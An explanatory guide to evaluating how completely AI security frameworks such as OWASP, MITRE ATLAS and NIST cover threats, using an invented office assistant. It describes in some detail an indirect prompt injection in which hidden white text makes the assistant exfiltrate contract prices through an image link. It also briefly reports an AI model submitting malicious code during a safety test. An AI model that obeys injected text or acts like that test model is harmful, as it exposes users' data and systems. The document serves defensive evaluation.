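# How to judge whether an AI security framework covers the threats it should

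## Threat taxonomies, control catalogues and what completeness can mean

An AI security framework is a published document that helps organisations decide what to defend in their AI systems, and how. It contains a threat taxonomy (an organised list of the ways attackers can harm a system), a control catalogue (a list of safeguards to put in place), or both. Many of the best-known frameworks come from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation), MITRE (a non-profit American research organisation) and NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology). Companies and public bodies use them to design systems, plan tests and answer auditors. If a framework omits a threat, its users can easily leave that threat undefended, because a team that plans its tests around the listed risks has little reason to test for others.

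So it matters whether a list is complete. But the frameworks list different kinds of things, and "complete" has at least three meanings. Completeness in one sense takes no effort to achieve, and in another sense nobody can prove it.

### One attack in several vocabularies

In an invented example, an office assistant built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text, reads an employee's email, retrieves company documents and proposes changes to program code. It is an agent because it plans and takes actions through tools. An outsider sends the employee an email containing an instruction to look up the latest contract prices and write them into the web address of an image. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so the employee doesn't see it. When she asks for a summary of her email, the model reads the whole message, follows the instruction and includes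 the image in its reply. Her computer loads the image automatically, and the request for it sends the prices to the outsider's server.

This is prompt injection, in which an AI model follows instructions in text it was given as data. Real products have had the same weakness. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of which AI threats insurers cover, cites EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that required no click from the victim.

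A threat is a way somebody could harm a system; here, an outsider could extract documents by sending an email. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat succeed. The assistant's main vulnerability is that the model receives the employee's request and the outsider's message as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. A vulnerability can also be a specific flaw in one product, such as EchoLeak, which is listed in the public register of such flaws as CVE-2025-32711. A control is a safeguard that makes the attack harder or less harmful. For example, the company could block images from unknown servers or deny the assistant access to contracts while it handles outside email.

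OWASP lists risks, meaning threats together with some judgement of how likely and how harmful they are. OWASP (2026) describes its Top 10 for LLM Applications as a guide to the most critical security risks of such software. The white-letter email involves at least four of the ten risks named in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The attack enters through prompt injection and results in sensitive information disclosure. Excessive agency also applies if the assistant had more access than its job needed, and improper output handling applies because the reply went unchecked to a program that loads images.

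MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogues attacks on AI systems from the attacker's side. Its basic unit is the technique, which is something the attacker does, and its sixteen tactics, such as initial access and exfiltration, describe the attacker's aim at each stage. In these terms, the email is a sequence of techniques. The white letters are LLM Prompt Obfuscation, and the instruction arriving through a message is the indirect form of LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051.001). The search for prices is AI Agent Tool Invocation. The image used to exfiltrate the prices is LLM Response Rendering, whose entry describes almost exactly this trick.

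In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy that classifies attacks on machine learning by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. An evaluator would classify the email as an attack on a deployed generative model by someone who wants private data, can write text that the model will read, and knows nothing about the model's internals.

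NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) describe NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a framework for managing the risks of AI to individuals, organisations and society. It lists outcomes of good management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It has no entry for the email, but a company working through it would check whether somebody had identified the risk of hostile email, measured it and taken responsibility for it.

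A company looking for safeguards might turn to OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a 384-page guide that covers both threats and controls. It lists prompt injection among the threats that arrive through a system's inputs. A separate chapter covers controls that every organisation should have, such as limiting the data a system holds and limiting the effects of unwanted behaviour.

| Framework | Publisher | Unit listed | Intended user | Edition |
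|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | Risk | Developers, architects, security teams and their chiefs | 2026 (3 August 2026) |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Risk | Teams that build or secure agents | 2026 (December 2025) |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Technique | Security teams defending AI systems | 2026.07, in a monthly series |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Management outcome | Organisations that develop, deploy or use AI | 1.0 (January 2023) |
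| Adversarial Machine Learning, SP 2400-102 | NIST | Attack class, with mitigations | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems | Draft of 9 November 2026; comments due 18 December |
| AI Exchange | OWASP | Threat and control | Practitioners, researchers, industry and policymakers | Continuously updated |

Some of these editions will soon change. According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), ATLAS now has a monthly release, so any statement about its coverage needs an edition number. The NIST draft may change after the comment period. Until NIST finishes it, the latest final version is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The new draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where its predecessor used "AI", which will confuse readers who search for the older term. OWASP is also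 adding controls, and in September 2026 it announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agents (OWASP, 2026).

Threat lists use different units, so the length of a list is a poor guide to its breadth. Leung and colleagues assembled 55 threats, largely from OWASP and MITRE lists, and acknowledge that the number partly reflects how finely those lists divide the subject. Not all publishers aim for completeness, either. OWASP's list of the ten most critical risks omits others on purpose, so if a company treats it as complete, the fault is the company's rather than OWASP's.

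### Three meanings of completeness

People who study taxonomies generally want a good one to leave nothing out, but they use different words for this property. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) lists it as *comprehensiveness*, the capacity to categorise all objects in the taxonomy's domain. *Towards an Improved Taxonomy of Attacks related to Digital Identities* (2024) calls it *completeness*, and uses "comprehensiveness" to mean that experts can understand the taxonomy. An evaluator who compares quality claims across papers has to check which meaning each paper uses.

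The word "all" is harder to interpret. "All objects" could mean every case that could arise, every case anyone knows of, or every case that will arise later.

A taxonomy is *logically* complete if every conceivable case falls into some class, *empirically* complete if every known case does, and *prospectively* complete if cases nobody has seen yet will also fit into a class. A company that buys an office assistant today and expects to run it for three years needs some prospective completeness. Publishers can usually show only empirical completeness, and the structure of a list can by itself guarantee only logical completeness.

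You can make any list of threat classes logically complete, even a bad one, by adding a last class called "other", defined as everything that does not belong in the classes above it. Every possible attack then has a place. But this requires no knowledge of AI or attackers, so a company that files the white-letter email under "other" learns only that the email does not fit elsewhere, and "other" comes with no controls.

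Taxonomy builders can legitimately add a value to a dimension just to make its values exhaustive. An influential method by Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann requires the values of each dimension to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, as *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies* (2026) recounts. Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025) built on that method in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*. They gave each theme of abuse, such as religion or age, a value called "irrelevant", and they state that it is there to make the values exhaustive. A text that has nothing to do with religion needs some value on the religion dimension, but including that value isn't evidence that the themes themselves cover the subject.

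Dividing cases by a yes-or-no property covers every case, as an "other" category does, but less visibly. For example, either the attacker types the hostile instruction into the assistant or it arrives by some other route, so every injection fits one of the two categories. These categories are more informative than "other" because they call for different controls. ATLAS has had nearly this division, into direct and indirect injection, since October 2023. In November 2025, MITRE added a "triggered" form, in which the instruction stays inactive until a user's action or a system event activates it. Most such instructions would arguably have fitted under "indirect" already, but the addition makes sense if defenders need to know that an instruction can stay inactive, which a division by route cannot express.

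Testing a framework for empirical completeness means collecting cases and trying to place each one in the framework. The result holds only for that collection, so a claim that a framework covers "all known attacks" is a claim about the attacks found in one database or literature search on a particular date.

Prospective completeness cannot be proved. If each class in a framework describes a mechanism specific enough to suggest a control, proving that every future attack will fit requires showing that no other mechanism is possible, and nobody can examine mechanisms that have not been invented. Broadening the classes until every possible attack fits turns the claim back into one of logical completeness, and the classes no longer suggest controls.

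A catalogue's perfect record so far is also weaker evidence about future cases than it would be in other fields. A botanist whose key has identified the last thousand plants in a valley can expect it to identify most of the next hundred, because the plants don't change in response to the key. Attackers can read ATLAS, and if defenders concentrate on the techniques it lists, attackers gain by looking for others. The next attacks are therefore not a random draw from the same population as the last ones. The systems change too. ATLAS has an entry, created in September 2025, for planting false memories in an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. Hardly any deployed system had such a memory in 2020, so the entry would have been of little use then.

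A catalogue can become incomplete as new threats appear, and ATLAS is an example. MITRE began it in October 2020 and added an entry for prompt injection in October 2023. An organisation that had adopted the first edition as its full list of attacks would have had no specific class for what OWASP now ranks as the leading risk to LLM applications. ATT&CK, MITRE's much older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, is also still growing. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describe new AI-focused techniques in the October release.

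Some evidence, however, suggests that existing threat classes can still apply after a large change in attackers' tools. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to numerous incidents in which intruders used AI agents to automate their work. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, a notice dated 1 December 2026, CISA says these tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques or the vulnerabilities. But this finding concerns AI used against ordinary networks, where cataloguers have had many years to fill in the classes. It is much weaker evidence about attacks on AI systems, whose own features keep changing.

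No number of successes can prove that a framework is prospectively complete, because a single attack within its scope that fits none of its classes would disprove it. Evaluators can still gather evidence about how often the framework fails on cases its makers had not seen, and that failure rate can be low enough for a given purpose without being zero.

### Completeness and soundness as fractions

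For a fixed set of cases, empirical completeness reduces to a fraction. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues give a version, taken from earlier work by Kaplan and others, that carries over easily to security:

**completeness = cases that fit at least one class ÷ all cases**

Its counterpart runs in the other direction and catches classes that correspond to nothing:

**soundness = classes that contain at least one case ÷ all classes**

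Completeness and soundness both lie between 0 and 1, and a list can score well on one and badly on the other. If a committee adds fifty imaginary attacks to a framework, completeness cannot fall and may rise by luck, while soundness drops. If the committee instead deletes every class that lacks a recorded incident, soundness rises to 1, but the framework no longer lists any threat ahead of its first recorded incident.

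Adding an "other" class to a taxonomy can raise both its completeness and soundness scores, even though it adds no information about attacks. Suppose an evaluator collects 20 cases relevant to the office assistant and tries to place them in a taxonomy of ten classes. Seventeen cases fit, so completeness is 17/20, or 0.85. Eight of the ten classes receive at least one case, so soundness is 8/10, or 0.80. If the publisher then adds "other", the three remaining cases fit there, completeness rises to 20/20, and soundness rises to 9/11, or about 0.82.

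The fix is to leave the catch-all class out of both fractions and count cases that fit only there as unplaced. The scores return to 0.85 and 0.80, and the residual rate, which is the share of unplaced cases, is 3 in 20, or 15 per cent. Used this way, an "other" class is useful because it collects the cases that the next edition ought to explain.

Even with this repair, replacing the ten classes with one, "attack on the assistant", would make both fractions equal 1. The formulas count whether a case has a class, not whether the class is useful. For a defender, completeness is therefore the degree to which all threats within a stated scope have classes that describe them *usefully*. The evaluator must decide how detailed a useful class has to be before any fraction means much.

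The choice of cases matters just as much. The taxonomy by Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues scored 0.99 for completeness and 0.96 for soundness, but they tested it on the same labels they had built it from, which came from 18 existing datasets of abusive language. A high completeness score was therefore almost guaranteed. It shows that the taxonomy covers nearly all of those labels, but it is little evidence that the taxonomy would cover another dataset. A security framework built from an incident database will likewise score well on that database.

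Soundness needs even more care, because a class with no cases may be superfluous, or the collection of cases may be too narrow, a possibility that Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues raise. In AI security the second explanation is often more likely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP kept prompt injection in first place in 2026 although the number of recorded incidents is relatively low. Victims may not notice that a document was stolen, and those who do have little reason to announce it. An evaluator who counted only public incidents would mark down classes that practitioners have good grounds to fear.

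An evaluator deciding how much evidence makes a case real can borrow a scale from ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity label for each technique. The lowest level, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The next level is "demonstrated", and the highest is "realized", for techniques that attackers have used in real attacks. In the 2026.07 edition, prompt injection as a whole is "realized", but the indirect form, used in the white-letter email, is only "demonstrated". The indirect class would therefore count as filled if laboratory results were enough for the soundness score, but as empty if criminal use were required. The laxer standard seems better for a company choosing its defences, because the company would want a class for the email attack before the first theft.

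Readers still need to read the entries as well as the labels. In the same edition, MITRE labels deepfake-assisted phishing, which uses a cloned voice or face to deceive a victim, as only "feasible". But the references for that entry include a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup 25 million dollars.

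## Fixing the purpose, the scope and the criteria

How useful a threat class is depends on the job, so an evaluator can't judge whether a framework is complete before writing down the decision it will support. For example, an evaluator can't answer "Is ATLAS complete?" but can answer "Can our design team use the 2026.07 edition of ATLAS as its only list of threats when it reviews the office assistant?" The answer determines whether the team uses the list alone or adds threats of its own.

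Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, use computers to show that the right classes depend on the user's purpose. A buyer who cares about processing power needs classes based on things like processor speed and memory, while one who cares about how people use the machine needs classes based on things like the user interface. Neither classification is wrong. Nickerson and his colleagues advise builders to start from the expected users and what those users will do. They aim for useful taxonomies rather than "best" or "correct" ones, which they think nobody can define.

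A taxonomy can even cover more than its alternative and still fail at its job. *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies* describes taxonomies of customer feedback that an AI agent built for two commercial products. Each covered more of the product's documented terms than the taxonomy already in use, by 0.86 to 0.72 in the widest case. But companies also use such a taxonomy to give each team its own branch of complaints. In the generated taxonomies, between a third and three-quarters of the records fell under more than one top-level branch, against about a fifth in the existing ones. That comparison is biased toward the existing taxonomies, because their builders had used similar checks. A comparison of two runs of the same agent on the same data gives cleaner evidence. The share of records under more than one top-level branch differed by 27 percentage points between the runs, although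 the usual quality checks rated them about equally.

### Four uses of a threat list

In a design review, engineers go through a planned system and ask what could go wrong in each part, while the design is still easy to change. Omissions are serious here because the team may never discuss a threat that isn't on the framework's list. Overlap does little harm, since a team led to the white-letter email by both "prompt injection" and "excessive agency" only spends a few extra minutes on it. The list must be short enough to work through in a meeting, and its classes must be specific enough to suggest a change in the design.

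A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and it needs more detail from a framework. It has to turn a topic such as "prompt injection" into a specific test, such as hiding an instruction in white text in an incoming email and then asking for a summary. ATLAS techniques are closer to this level of detail than OWASP risks are. A red team also wants recent entries and can tolerate speculative ones, since trying an attack that fails may take only an afternoon. Omissions matter less than in a design review, provided the plan leaves time for attacks that aren't on any list.

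Incident coding means assigning each incident to a class in order to count incidents. Overlapping classes are a problem for this purpose because coders may count the same incident differently. The white-letter email involves at least four of OWASP's ten risks, so one coder might count it four times and another once. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, a scheme for security response teams, accepts that an incident can belong to several classes. It also strongly advises organisations that exchange figures to use only the main categories, because the finer ones would cause confusion. The classes also need to stay stable, because otherwise a rise in incidents from one year to the next may reflect only a new edition of the framework.

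An auditor checks whether an organisation has done what it promised or what a rule requires, so each entry must be something the auditor can confirm from evidence, such as a test report or a system setting. The entries can be broad. Launius (2018), in *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats*, argues that comparing the risk of high-level threat categories helps leaders decide how to protect their organisation. But while an auditor can easily confirm that "the organisation has assessed the risk of hostile input", that entry gives a red team no specific attack to try.

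A framework can serve one of these uses well and another badly, so an evaluator with two uses in mind should expect two verdicts.

### The scope questions

The scope determines which threats count as omissions, so changing it can change a framework's score even if the framework stays the same. In the earlier illustration, 17 of 20 cases fitted a class, for a completeness of 0.85. Suppose the three that didn't fit were all accidents. An evaluator who limits the scope to malicious acts removes them and reports a completeness of 17/17, or 1. Both figures are correct for their scopes, but the second is misleading if the company also wanted protection from accidents.

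Before asking about attackers, an evaluator needs to decide **which parts of the system and which stages of its life** the framework should cover, because what attackers can do depends on what they can reach. The parts include people. *Towards an Improved Taxonomy of Attacks related to Digital Identities* cites an evaluation by Derbyshire and colleagues, who tried established attack taxonomies on real attacks and found that several left humans out. An office assistant whose safety depends on an employee clicking "approve" needs a threat list that includes tricking the employee. As for stages, a company that rents its model can't inspect the training, but it does control the configuration, permissions and updates.

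It is better to describe the attackers in scope by what they can reach than by who they are. An outsider who can only send email has different options from an employee with a password or a supplier who can alter the model. If a teenager and a foreign intelligence service can each only send one email, they start with the same access, though the intelligence service will probably use it more skilfully.

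Frameworks often mix three kinds of threat: **attacks on AI**, **attacks using AI**, and **harm that an AI system starts itself**. ATLAS covers both prompt injection, which is an attack on an AI system, and deepfake-assisted phishing, in which the attacker uses AI and the victim may own none. The intrusions in CISA's notice are also attacks using AI. In the third kind, an AI system does harm that no attacker asked for. For example, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026.

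**Should the scope include accidents as well as malicious acts?** Traditional computer security leaves accidents out. Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, defined the field as "preventing attackers from achieving objectives through unauthorized access or unauthorized use". Suppose the office assistant confuses two customers with similar names and drafts an email that gives one of them the other's prices, and the employee approves it without looking closely. The company has lost the same information as in the white-letter attack, but there was no attacker, so a list built on Howard's definition has no class for the event. Harm that an AI system starts itself is harder to classify, because it may be neither an accident in the usual sense nor the act of a person. An evaluator should state explicitly whether the scope includes such harm, because the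 word "malicious" doesn't settle it.

### Where the quality criteria come from

After fixing the purpose and scope, the evaluator needs criteria for judging the list. These criteria come from two bodies of work, which overlap more than their different terms suggest.

The older set of criteria comes from computer security. Edward Amoroso's 1994 textbook *Fundamentals of Computer Security Technology* lists six properties of a good attack taxonomy. The classes should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive and unambiguous. Classification should be repeatable, meaning that different people get the same result, and the taxonomy should be accepted and useful. Howard adopted these properties and used them again with Longstaff in the 1998 paper *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*.

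Howard (1998) recounts in *Security Incidents on the Internet* that he built his taxonomy to classify 4,299 incidents reported between 1989 and 1995, so exclusive classes and repeatable results naturally mattered to him. He sorted attacks by their results into five groups, which *Classifying Cyber Events* (2019) lists: the attacker may corrupt data, disclose information, block a service, use a service without paying for it, or gain more access than before. The white-letter email fits easily under disclosure of information almost thirty years later, which is impressive, but a defender of the office assistant learns almost nothing from that class about what to change.

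Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, disputed the assumption that a flaw has one natural class. They held that a taxonomy should identify each item uniquely, and argued that leading taxonomies of the time failed this test because a flaw's class depended on the level at which the analyst looked at the system. The same problem arises with the office assistant. An analyst who looks at the model sees a failure to separate instructions from data, one who looks at the chat window sees a failure to check output before displaying it, and one who looks at the document store sees excessive access. All three correctly describe the same weakness. This is almost an advantage in a design review, since each view suggests a different control. But incident coding needs a rule for choosing the level, because without one analysts can put the same incident in different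 classes.

The other tradition comes from information systems research. Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and found that 30 didn't identify the method used to build them. Their own method requires the values in each dimension to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so every object must have exactly one value per dimension. By this standard, OWASP's Top 10 isn't a taxonomy if its ten risks are treated as values of a single dimension, because the white-letter email has at least four of them. That disqualifies the list as a coding scheme, but it would be a poor reason to reject it for a design review.

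Nickerson and colleagues also proposed that a useful taxonomy should be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. They call these conditions necessary, but say they can't give satisfactory sufficient conditions, which probably depend on the taxonomy's expected use. The five criteria are still widely used, for example in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026).

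Their method works by repeated revision, so it needs ending conditions that tell the builder when to stop. The five qualities serve as the subjective conditions. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026), a taxonomy of beginners' programming errors, lists six objective conditions drawn from the method. The builder must have examined all the objects or a representative sample. In the last round, the builder must not have merged or split any objects, added any dimensions or values, or merged or split any dimensions or values. Each value must be unique within its dimension, and no combination of values may appear twice.

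These conditions can be checked, which makes them better than stopping when the builders feel finished. But three of the six test only whether the taxonomy has stopped changing. It would also stop changing if the last round contained only variants of an attack the builders already knew. Only the condition about a representative sample guards against this, and nobody has a register of all attacks on AI agents to sample from. A publisher's statement that its list has stabilised is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

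In *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes*, Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen (2023) gathered the scattered criteria from 324 publications. An earlier review of part of this literature had counted 43 criteria, 17 of them undefined in the papers that used them. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen merged duplicates and kept seven. Five are those of Nickerson and colleagues. The other two, mutual exclusiveness and reliability, are close to what Amoroso and Howard had called "mutually exclusive" and "repeatable".

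| Criterion | What it requires | What counts against the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Every known object in the domain has a class | Cases that fit no class |
| Robustness | Classes separate objects that differ in ways that matter | Cases that share a class without sharing the features that justify it |
| Conciseness | As few dimensions and classes as possible | Classes that stay empty after a representative sample |
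| Extensibility | The structure allows changes | No documented way to add or alter classes |
| Explanatory power | Features lead to the class, and the class reveals features | Slow or wrong decisions by people using it |
| Mutual exclusiveness | No object has two classes in one dimension | Cases with two classes |
| Reliability | Classification is consistent | Disagreement between coders, or by one coder on two dates |

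Counting such failures takes expertise and time, and Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen found that it required too much of both for their comparison of six taxonomies. They instead judged comprehensiveness by asking whether the builders used diverse sources, had diverse backgrounds, used diverse methods of analysis and obtained an outside review. These four questions are sensible for a quick choice between two taxonomies, but they can't replace a count, because a diverse committee can still overlook email, even after a good outside review.

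### Criteria that conflict

No list can score as high as possible on every criterion. Conciseness and comprehensiveness conflict almost by definition. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen use a formula by Prat and colleagues:

**conciseness = 1 ÷ (1 + ln(S − 1))**

Here S is the sum of 1/depth over all categories and classes, where an entry directly under the root has depth 1. Adding an entry increases S and so lowers conciseness, but it can never lower completeness, because every case that had a class still has one. By this formula, a flat list of ten threats scores about 0.31, and a flat list of twenty scores about 0.25. Whether the longer list is worth the loss of conciseness depends on who has to read it.

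Exhaustiveness also conflicts with exclusiveness. *TaxCE* (2026) describes a system that builds taxonomies automatically, including a step that merges near-duplicate concepts. Removing that step raised exhaustiveness from 77.9 to 79.2 but lowered exclusiveness from 85.8 to 71.4. A security committee that accepts every proposed entry to be safe may well get the same result, with slightly better coverage but far more overlap between entries.

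A well-structured taxonomy may still have poor coverage. *ATLAS: Agentic Taxonomy of Large-Scale Software Ecosystems* (2026), which is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue, compares five ways of building a taxonomy of software projects. The taxonomy that a language model wrote from its own knowledge alone scored highest for structure, at 85.72 per cent, but only 43.10 per cent for how well it accommodated real projects. The best method overall scored 76.46 per cent and 91.35 per cent on the same two measures.

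Nickerson and colleagues note another conflict, between conciseness and robustness, since a list with few classes can't distinguish many kinds of threat. This conflict isn't inevitable. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen compared two classifications of construction work that had the same conciseness score, 0.11, but one was more robust, scoring 0.79 against 0.63. Frequent revision makes a list more current but less stable. ATLAS's monthly releases suit a red team but make it harder to compare this year's incidents with last year's.

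When criteria conflict, the intended use decides which should take priority. Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen compared two cybersecurity taxonomies, one from European institutions with 188 lowest-level classes and another from a research group with 1,529. The European one was more concise and looked more comprehensive. They still chose the larger one because it scored higher for robustness (0.57 against 0.31) and they wanted software to do the classifying. They add that human classifiers would probably value conciseness and explanatory power more, so a team choosing a list for a design meeting might reasonably prefer the smaller one.

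### The office assistant and its acceptance statements

In the invented example, the company plans to run its office assistant for three years. It wants to know whether one named edition of one framework can serve as the only threat list for the design review before launch.

| Part | What flows in | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The employee's requests and the assistant's replies | Display replies and load images from the web |
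| Controlling program | Data from all the other parts | Assemble the model's input and run the tool calls that the model requests |
| Model, rented from a supplier | Requests, email, documents, code and notes, as one stream of text | Produce replies and tool calls |
| Mailbox | Email from anybody | Supply all messages; send one only after the employee approves it |
| Document store | Files from employees and customers | Supply any file the employee may open, including contracts |
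| Code repository | Code from staff and packages from outside | Supply code and accept proposed changes, which a programmer must approve |
| Notes | Summaries that the model writes after each session | Supply those summaries in later sessions |

The scope covers design, configuration, daily use and updates. It includes outsiders who can send an email, supply a document or publish a software package, and employees who try to see more than they should. It also includes harm that the assistant itself initiates and accidents in which it misuses a tool.

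The company excludes ordinary break-ins to its network, which its existing security programme covers, and deepfake calls to staff, which its fraud team handles. It also excludes the supplier's training process, which it can't inspect. But a model that arrives with a hidden flaw stays in scope, because it would act through the company's own mailbox and code. Every exclusion needs an owner, because otherwise it leaves a gap that the evaluation doesn't report.

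The evaluator then turns the criteria into acceptance statements, each of which an observation could prove false. "The framework is comprehensive and up to date" doesn't qualify, because its defenders can always reply that it is comprehensive enough. The numbers in the acceptance statements below are illustrative, and "serious" describes a threat that could expose contracts, send email or change code without the employee's informed consent.

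1. Every part in the table has at least one threat class whose written definition applies to it.
2. Each of five scenarios written in advance has a class other than "other". They are the white-letter email, a hostile instruction in a customer's document, a false entry in the notes, a proposed code change that installs a malicious package, and the email with the wrong customer's prices.
3. For at least nine in ten of the cases that have a class, an engineer who sees only the class description can name a design change that would help.
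4. Two reviewers who work separately reach an agreement of at least 0.7, corrected for chance.
5. Of 60 cases from sources that the framework's makers did not use, at most six have no class.
6. Of the relevant events that became known in the year after the edition appeared, at most one in five has no class.
7. Every serious threat that the team derives from the table without consulting the framework has a class.
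8. Every class of serious threat leads to at least one control that the company can carry out without the supplier's help.

The criteria deliberately leave out mutual exclusiveness, because overlapping classes are acceptable in a design review. If the company later uses the framework to count incidents, it will need a new statement about cases that fit two classes, and it should probably require more agreement between reviewers. For an audit, it would need a statement that each entry can be confirmed from evidence.

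The statement should give the number of cases because a weak framework is more likely to pass when the sample is small. Suppose a framework has no class for 20 per cent of relevant cases, twice what statement 5 allows. With 20 independently drawn cases and a limit of two without a class, it would pass about 21 per cent of the time. With 60 cases and a limit of six, it would pass about 3 per cent of the time.

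The evaluator should write down and date the purpose, scope and criteria before opening the framework. Someone who has just read in the framework that injection is either direct or indirect will tend to ask whether it covers those two types, which it already does. Taxonomy builders have a similar discipline. Rogers and Crisan (2023), in *Tracing and Visualizing Human-ML/AI Collaborative Processes through Artifacts of Data Work*, fixed their ending conditions before they began and then went through eight rounds of development. If the evaluator later finds that a statement was badly worded and needs to change it, the report should give both versions and the result under each, so that readers can see whether the change turned a failure into a pass.

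## Checking the level of detail

Two of the acceptance statements for the office assistant conflict. One requires that an engineer who sees only a class description can usually name a helpful design change, which favours narrow classes. The other requires two reviewers to agree on where each case belongs, which is usually easier with broad classes. An evaluator therefore has to check how finely a framework divides its subject (its granularity) before counting what it covers.

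Classes that are too broad hide gaps, because every leak fits under "information disclosure" even if the framework's makers never thought about hostile email. Classes that are too narrow lead to inconsistent filing and miss similar attacks. Suppose a framework had separate classes for instructions hidden in white text, in one-point type and behind a picture. One email can use all three, so reviewers will file it in different classes. An instruction hidden in a calendar invitation would fit none of them, although the defence against it may be the same.

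### The split test and the merge test

The split test shows whether two cases in the same class need different defences. The evaluator takes the two least similar cases that the class would hold, writes down what would have stopped each, and checks whether either defence would have stopped the other case. The white-letter email and the email with the wrong customer's prices both belong under "information disclosure". Blocking images from unknown servers would have stopped the white-letter attack but not the wrong prices, which went out in an ordinary email that the employee approved. Preventing that mistake requires a check that the prices belong to the recipient. A design team therefore needs to split "information disclosure" into at least two classes.

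In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that they needed more detailed categories when they coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. Earlier taxonomies typically had one broad class for psychological harm. The researchers added narrower types, such as sexualisation and compulsive use, after a pilot turned up cases that the general types couldn't describe without losing information. These two types of harm need different defences. In one case, students in Spain used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard aimed at its users' own safety could have protected them. A child's dependence on a companion chatbot calls for checks on that child's conversations over time.

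The merge test is whether two classes ever lead to different action. If nobody can describe a case where the team would act differently, the boundary only gives reviewers something to disagree about. Merging doesn't have to lose data. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes how the working group behind that list, which Lambros and Wilson lead, folded four narrow entries from its 20 candidates into broader ones. Incidents of each narrow kind still count towards the entry that absorbed it.

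Partial matches can also show that a threat class is too specific. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) matches incidents to precisely worded questions and records partial matches, which meet some parts of the definition but not others. It treats a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may be too specific. For example, a question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance would have few full matches but many partial ones, such as similar cases involving adults. An evaluator can apply the same check to a threat class.

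The results of both tests depend on how the framework will be used. A design team can treat white text and one-point type as one threat, because limiting what the assistant may do after reading outside email helps against both. A red team should keep them separate, because a filter may catch one and miss the other. Any two attacks differ in some detail of their remedy, so the tests also need a rule for when to stop splitting. For a design review, a sensible rule is to separate two attacks only if they call for different decisions about permissions, data flows or approvals, and to ignore differences in filter settings.

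### Levels in older security catalogues

A catalogue can offer both broad and narrow classes if it arranges them in levels. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of more than 900 software and hardware weaknesses, has four levels. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* has rules about which levels people may use when they record the cause of a specific flaw. The right-hand column of this table gives invented counterparts for the office assistant.

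| Level | What defines it | Use for recording a flaw | Invented counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | Cannot be made more abstract | Not recommended | The system mishandles untrusted input |
| Class | Abstract, and usually independent of any language or technology | Only if no accurate base or variant exists | The system treats data as instructions |
| Base | Mostly independent of technology, but detailed enough for specific methods of detection and prevention | Preferred | The model follows instructions in content it retrieves |
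| Variant | Tied to a type of product, language or technology | Preferred | The model follows hidden text in a formatted email |

MITRE's definition of a base weakness includes something like the split test, because it requires enough detail to suggest specific methods of prevention. MITRE also describes the levels by how many of five dimensions an entry specifies: behaviour, property, technology, language and resource. A class typically specifies one or two, a base two or three, and a variant three to five.

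MITRE labels every CWE entry to show whether users may map flaws to it: allowed, allowed with careful review, discouraged or prohibited. It allows mapping to cross-site scripting, a base weakness in which an attacker gets a web page to run hostile code. It discourages mapping to "improper input validation", a class, partly because people often chose it in vague reports when a more specific entry was available. It prohibits mapping to categories, informal groupings that help people navigate the list.

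AI security frameworks would benefit from similar labels. Without them, a reviewer who is unsure can always choose a broad heading, which makes coverage look better than it is. MITRE also invites users who can't find a suitable entry after a thorough search to report a possible gap.

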